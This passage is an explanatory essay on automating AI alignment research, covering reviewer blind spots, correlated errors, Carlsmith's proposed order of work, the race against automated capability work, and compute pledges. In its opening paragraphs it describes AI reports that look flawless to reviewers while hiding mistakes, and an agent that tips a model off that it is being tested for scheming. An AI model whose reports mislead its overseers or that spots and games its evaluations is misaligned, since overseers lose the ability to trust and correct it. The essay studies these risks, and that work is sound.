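Even an honest automated researcher could mislead people. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, argues that alignment research includes many tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Developers train AI partly on what people approve of, which removes the mistakes that people notice and leaves the others. Suppose a model's early reports contain 100 mistakes and reviewers notice 90 of them. Training might eliminate those 90, and later reports would then look flawless but still contain the other ten.

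An AI may also make mistakes that no reviewer thinks to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that saves a test for scheming in a file named "scheming_test", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. Copies of one model are likely to share blind spots. If ten studies each have a 20 per cent chance of being wrong, and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If they all depend on the same doubtful assumption, it could be as high as 20 per cent. The fire at Browns Ferry exposed a similar weakness in Rasmussen's estimate of reactor risk.

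Carlsmith's answer is to automate experimental work on alignment first and use it to improve the checking of conceptual work. He thinks that people can check experimental work roughly as well as they check biology or physics, because a wrong idea makes predictions that fail. He is less confident that they can check conceptual work, such as deciding what a collection of experiments proves about a system's safety, because there they can only think and argue. To improve the checking, an automated researcher could, for example, plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure which kinds of AI assistance help people find them.

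Bowkis and colleagues doubt that trial and error will be enough. Physicists can safely believe a false theory for a while because later experiments will expose it, but developers who believe a false safety assessment may release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. Carlsmith accepts that such an error could be very harmful, and that even the case for trusting the first automated researcher rests partly on conceptual judgement. His order of work still seems sensible, because it uses AI first where people can best tell whether its answers are right. But it also requires people to develop good methods of checking before they hand over the hardest questions.

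### The race with automated capability work

AI that can do safety research can probably do capability work too, perhaps better. Developers can often measure a new ability directly, whereas safety researchers have to rely on indirect signs of how a model will behave in use. Chen and colleagues also warn that some faults may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so experiments on them will be slow.

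A technology that speeds up both capability and safety research can still leave safety behind if it speeds up capability research more. Suppose people would need 36 months to build a dangerous model and 24 months to learn how to make it safe. If they start both together, the safety research finishes a year early. If AI makes capability research ten times as fast and safety research only four times as fast, the model takes 3.6 months and the safety research takes six.

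Carlsmith sees automated capability work as a reason to automate safety research too, since human safety researchers would otherwise fall even further behind. He also expects companies to pay for better ways of checking AI's work, which they need in order to automate biology, product design and much else. Some of those methods should help alignment researchers, but they may arrive too late. He answers the complaint that efforts to automate safety research also speed up capability work by arguing that companies already spend so much on capabilities that safety researchers would add relatively little.

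Carlsmith wants developers to hold back capability work to make time for alignment research, even if AI systems can automate that research. He calls it extremely dangerous to attempt a great deal of it in the middle of an intelligence explosion. The pacing that Amodei and others proposed in 2026 would be one way to give the research more time. Even then, a larger automated workforce could save only so much time, because some steps have to be done one after another.

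People can also try to make AI useful for a problem sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest collecting specialised data and preparing well-defined questions now. They think that gaining even a few months could be enormously valuable when progress is so fast. Carlsmith warns that people who expect AI to solve a problem may neglect the work they must do before it can.

Whoever runs the automated researchers will also have to give them computing power that could otherwise be used for capability work. A commitment to do this can easily lose its value. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured up to that date, a fixed amount that would become a smaller share as the company's total grew. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computing power available for running AI grows about 2.5-fold a year. If OpenAI's total grew at that rate for four years, it would be 39 times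 as large, and the pledge would amount to about half a per cent of it. The ELSI programme avoided this problem because it received a percentage of each year's genome budget.
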